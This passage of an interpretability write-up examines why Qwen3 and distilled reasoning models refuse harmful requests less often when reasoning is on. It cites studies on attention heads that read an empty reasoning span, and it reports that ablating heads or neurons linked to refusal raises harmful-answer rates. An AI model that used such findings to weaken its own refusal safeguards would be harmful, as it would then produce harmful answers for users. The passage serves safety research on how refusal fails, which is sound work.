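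### Heads that attend to an empty reasoning span

The Qwen3 models can also answer without reasoning. The template then contains an empty reasoning span: an opening marker, a blank line and a closing marker. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, compared the two modes on 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted answers rated 3 or higher as harmful.

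| Model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

Yan and colleagues measured two differences in means in Qwen3-4B. One compares harmful with harmless requests. The other compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, so it avoids the main weakness of the probe in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*.

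Harmful and harmless requests were clearly separable with reasoning on or off. Refused and answered requests were separable with reasoning off, particularly at the marker that closes the user's turn and, in later layers, inside the empty span. With reasoning on, refused and answered requests overlapped within the reasoning. But Yan and colleagues averaged the scores over many reasoning tokens, which could hide a signal present at only a few.

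They then looked for heads that attend to the empty span. They found the token each head attended to most when the model generated its first token, and selected the heads whose strongest attention shifted into the span when reasoning was off. Head 16 of layer 10, for example, shifted from the template word "assistant" to the span. The heads that did this most often were in the lower layers.

The empty span works like a longer chat template, so these heads fit the two-step route that Leong and colleagues' patching suggested.

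Passing the selection test is weak evidence that a head plays a role in refusal. A head that always attends to nearby formatting could pass, and it might do so on harmless requests too. With reasoning on, there is no empty span to attend to, and the first generated token begins the reasoning instead of the answer.

The ablation is more informative because it has a control. Yan and colleagues found that removing the selected heads' outputs lowered the refusal signal at the empty span more than removing the same number of random heads in each layer. They describe this as a lower refusal rate, but they measured a probe score, so it is unclear how many answers would change. In their experiment on MLP neurons, which did measure answers, switching off neurons associated with refusal raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 13.3 percentage points across the models tested, while switching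 off random neurons lowered it by 2.2 points.

Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers by 8.7 points, but it hardly changed where the heads attend. Among the quarter of heads whose attention moved most often, the share of requests on which it moved fell by only 0.8%. After layer 22, the average probe score at the blank line fell much more, from 0.336 to 0.188. So fine-tuning seems to have reduced the refusal-related information at the place where the heads attend.

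### How a model can recognise harm and still comply

These two studies suggest different ways reasoning can weaken refusal without erasing the model's information about harm. In the distilled models, some heads seem to write against refusal at the closing tokens. In Qwen3-4B, heads that support refusal read an empty span when reasoning is off, and that span is absent when reasoning is on. The Qwen3-Thinking models showed little or no fall in refusal at the closing tokens, so opposing heads are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

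Suppose a model refuses when its refusal total exceeds 2. The total could be 1 in three ways:

| Cause of compliance | Writes for refusal | Writes against refusal | Total | Total with half the opposition removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing heads | 5 | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| Supporting heads lack their input | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| The model doesn't recognise the harm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ablation in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* favours opposing writes over missing information, despite its missing controls, because removing opposition brings the refusal back only if there were opposing writes. MLP layers could also supply some of the opposition. Weng and colleagues found that these layers do most of the refusal writing just before the answer, but Yin and colleagues scored only attention heads.

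Yin, Han and Li, a different team, found that harm-related features also stay active in the middle layers of two ordinary Llama chat models, even when the models answer harmful requests.

Although a probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, some of Qwen3-4B's failures with reasoning on may come from a harm feature that is too weak. When Yan and colleagues added a sentence to each harmful request stating the user's bad intentions, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 22.9% to 5%. The added sentence should have made less difference if the feature had already been strong.

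A more decisive test would keep the reasoning text fixed and, only at the closing tokens, replace the suppressing heads' outputs with their outputs on requests the model refuses. It would need to be repeated with random heads as a control, and on harmless requests. If the model began to refuse harmless requests too, the replacement would be adding a general push towards refusal rather than revealing a judgement that the heads had been suppressing.
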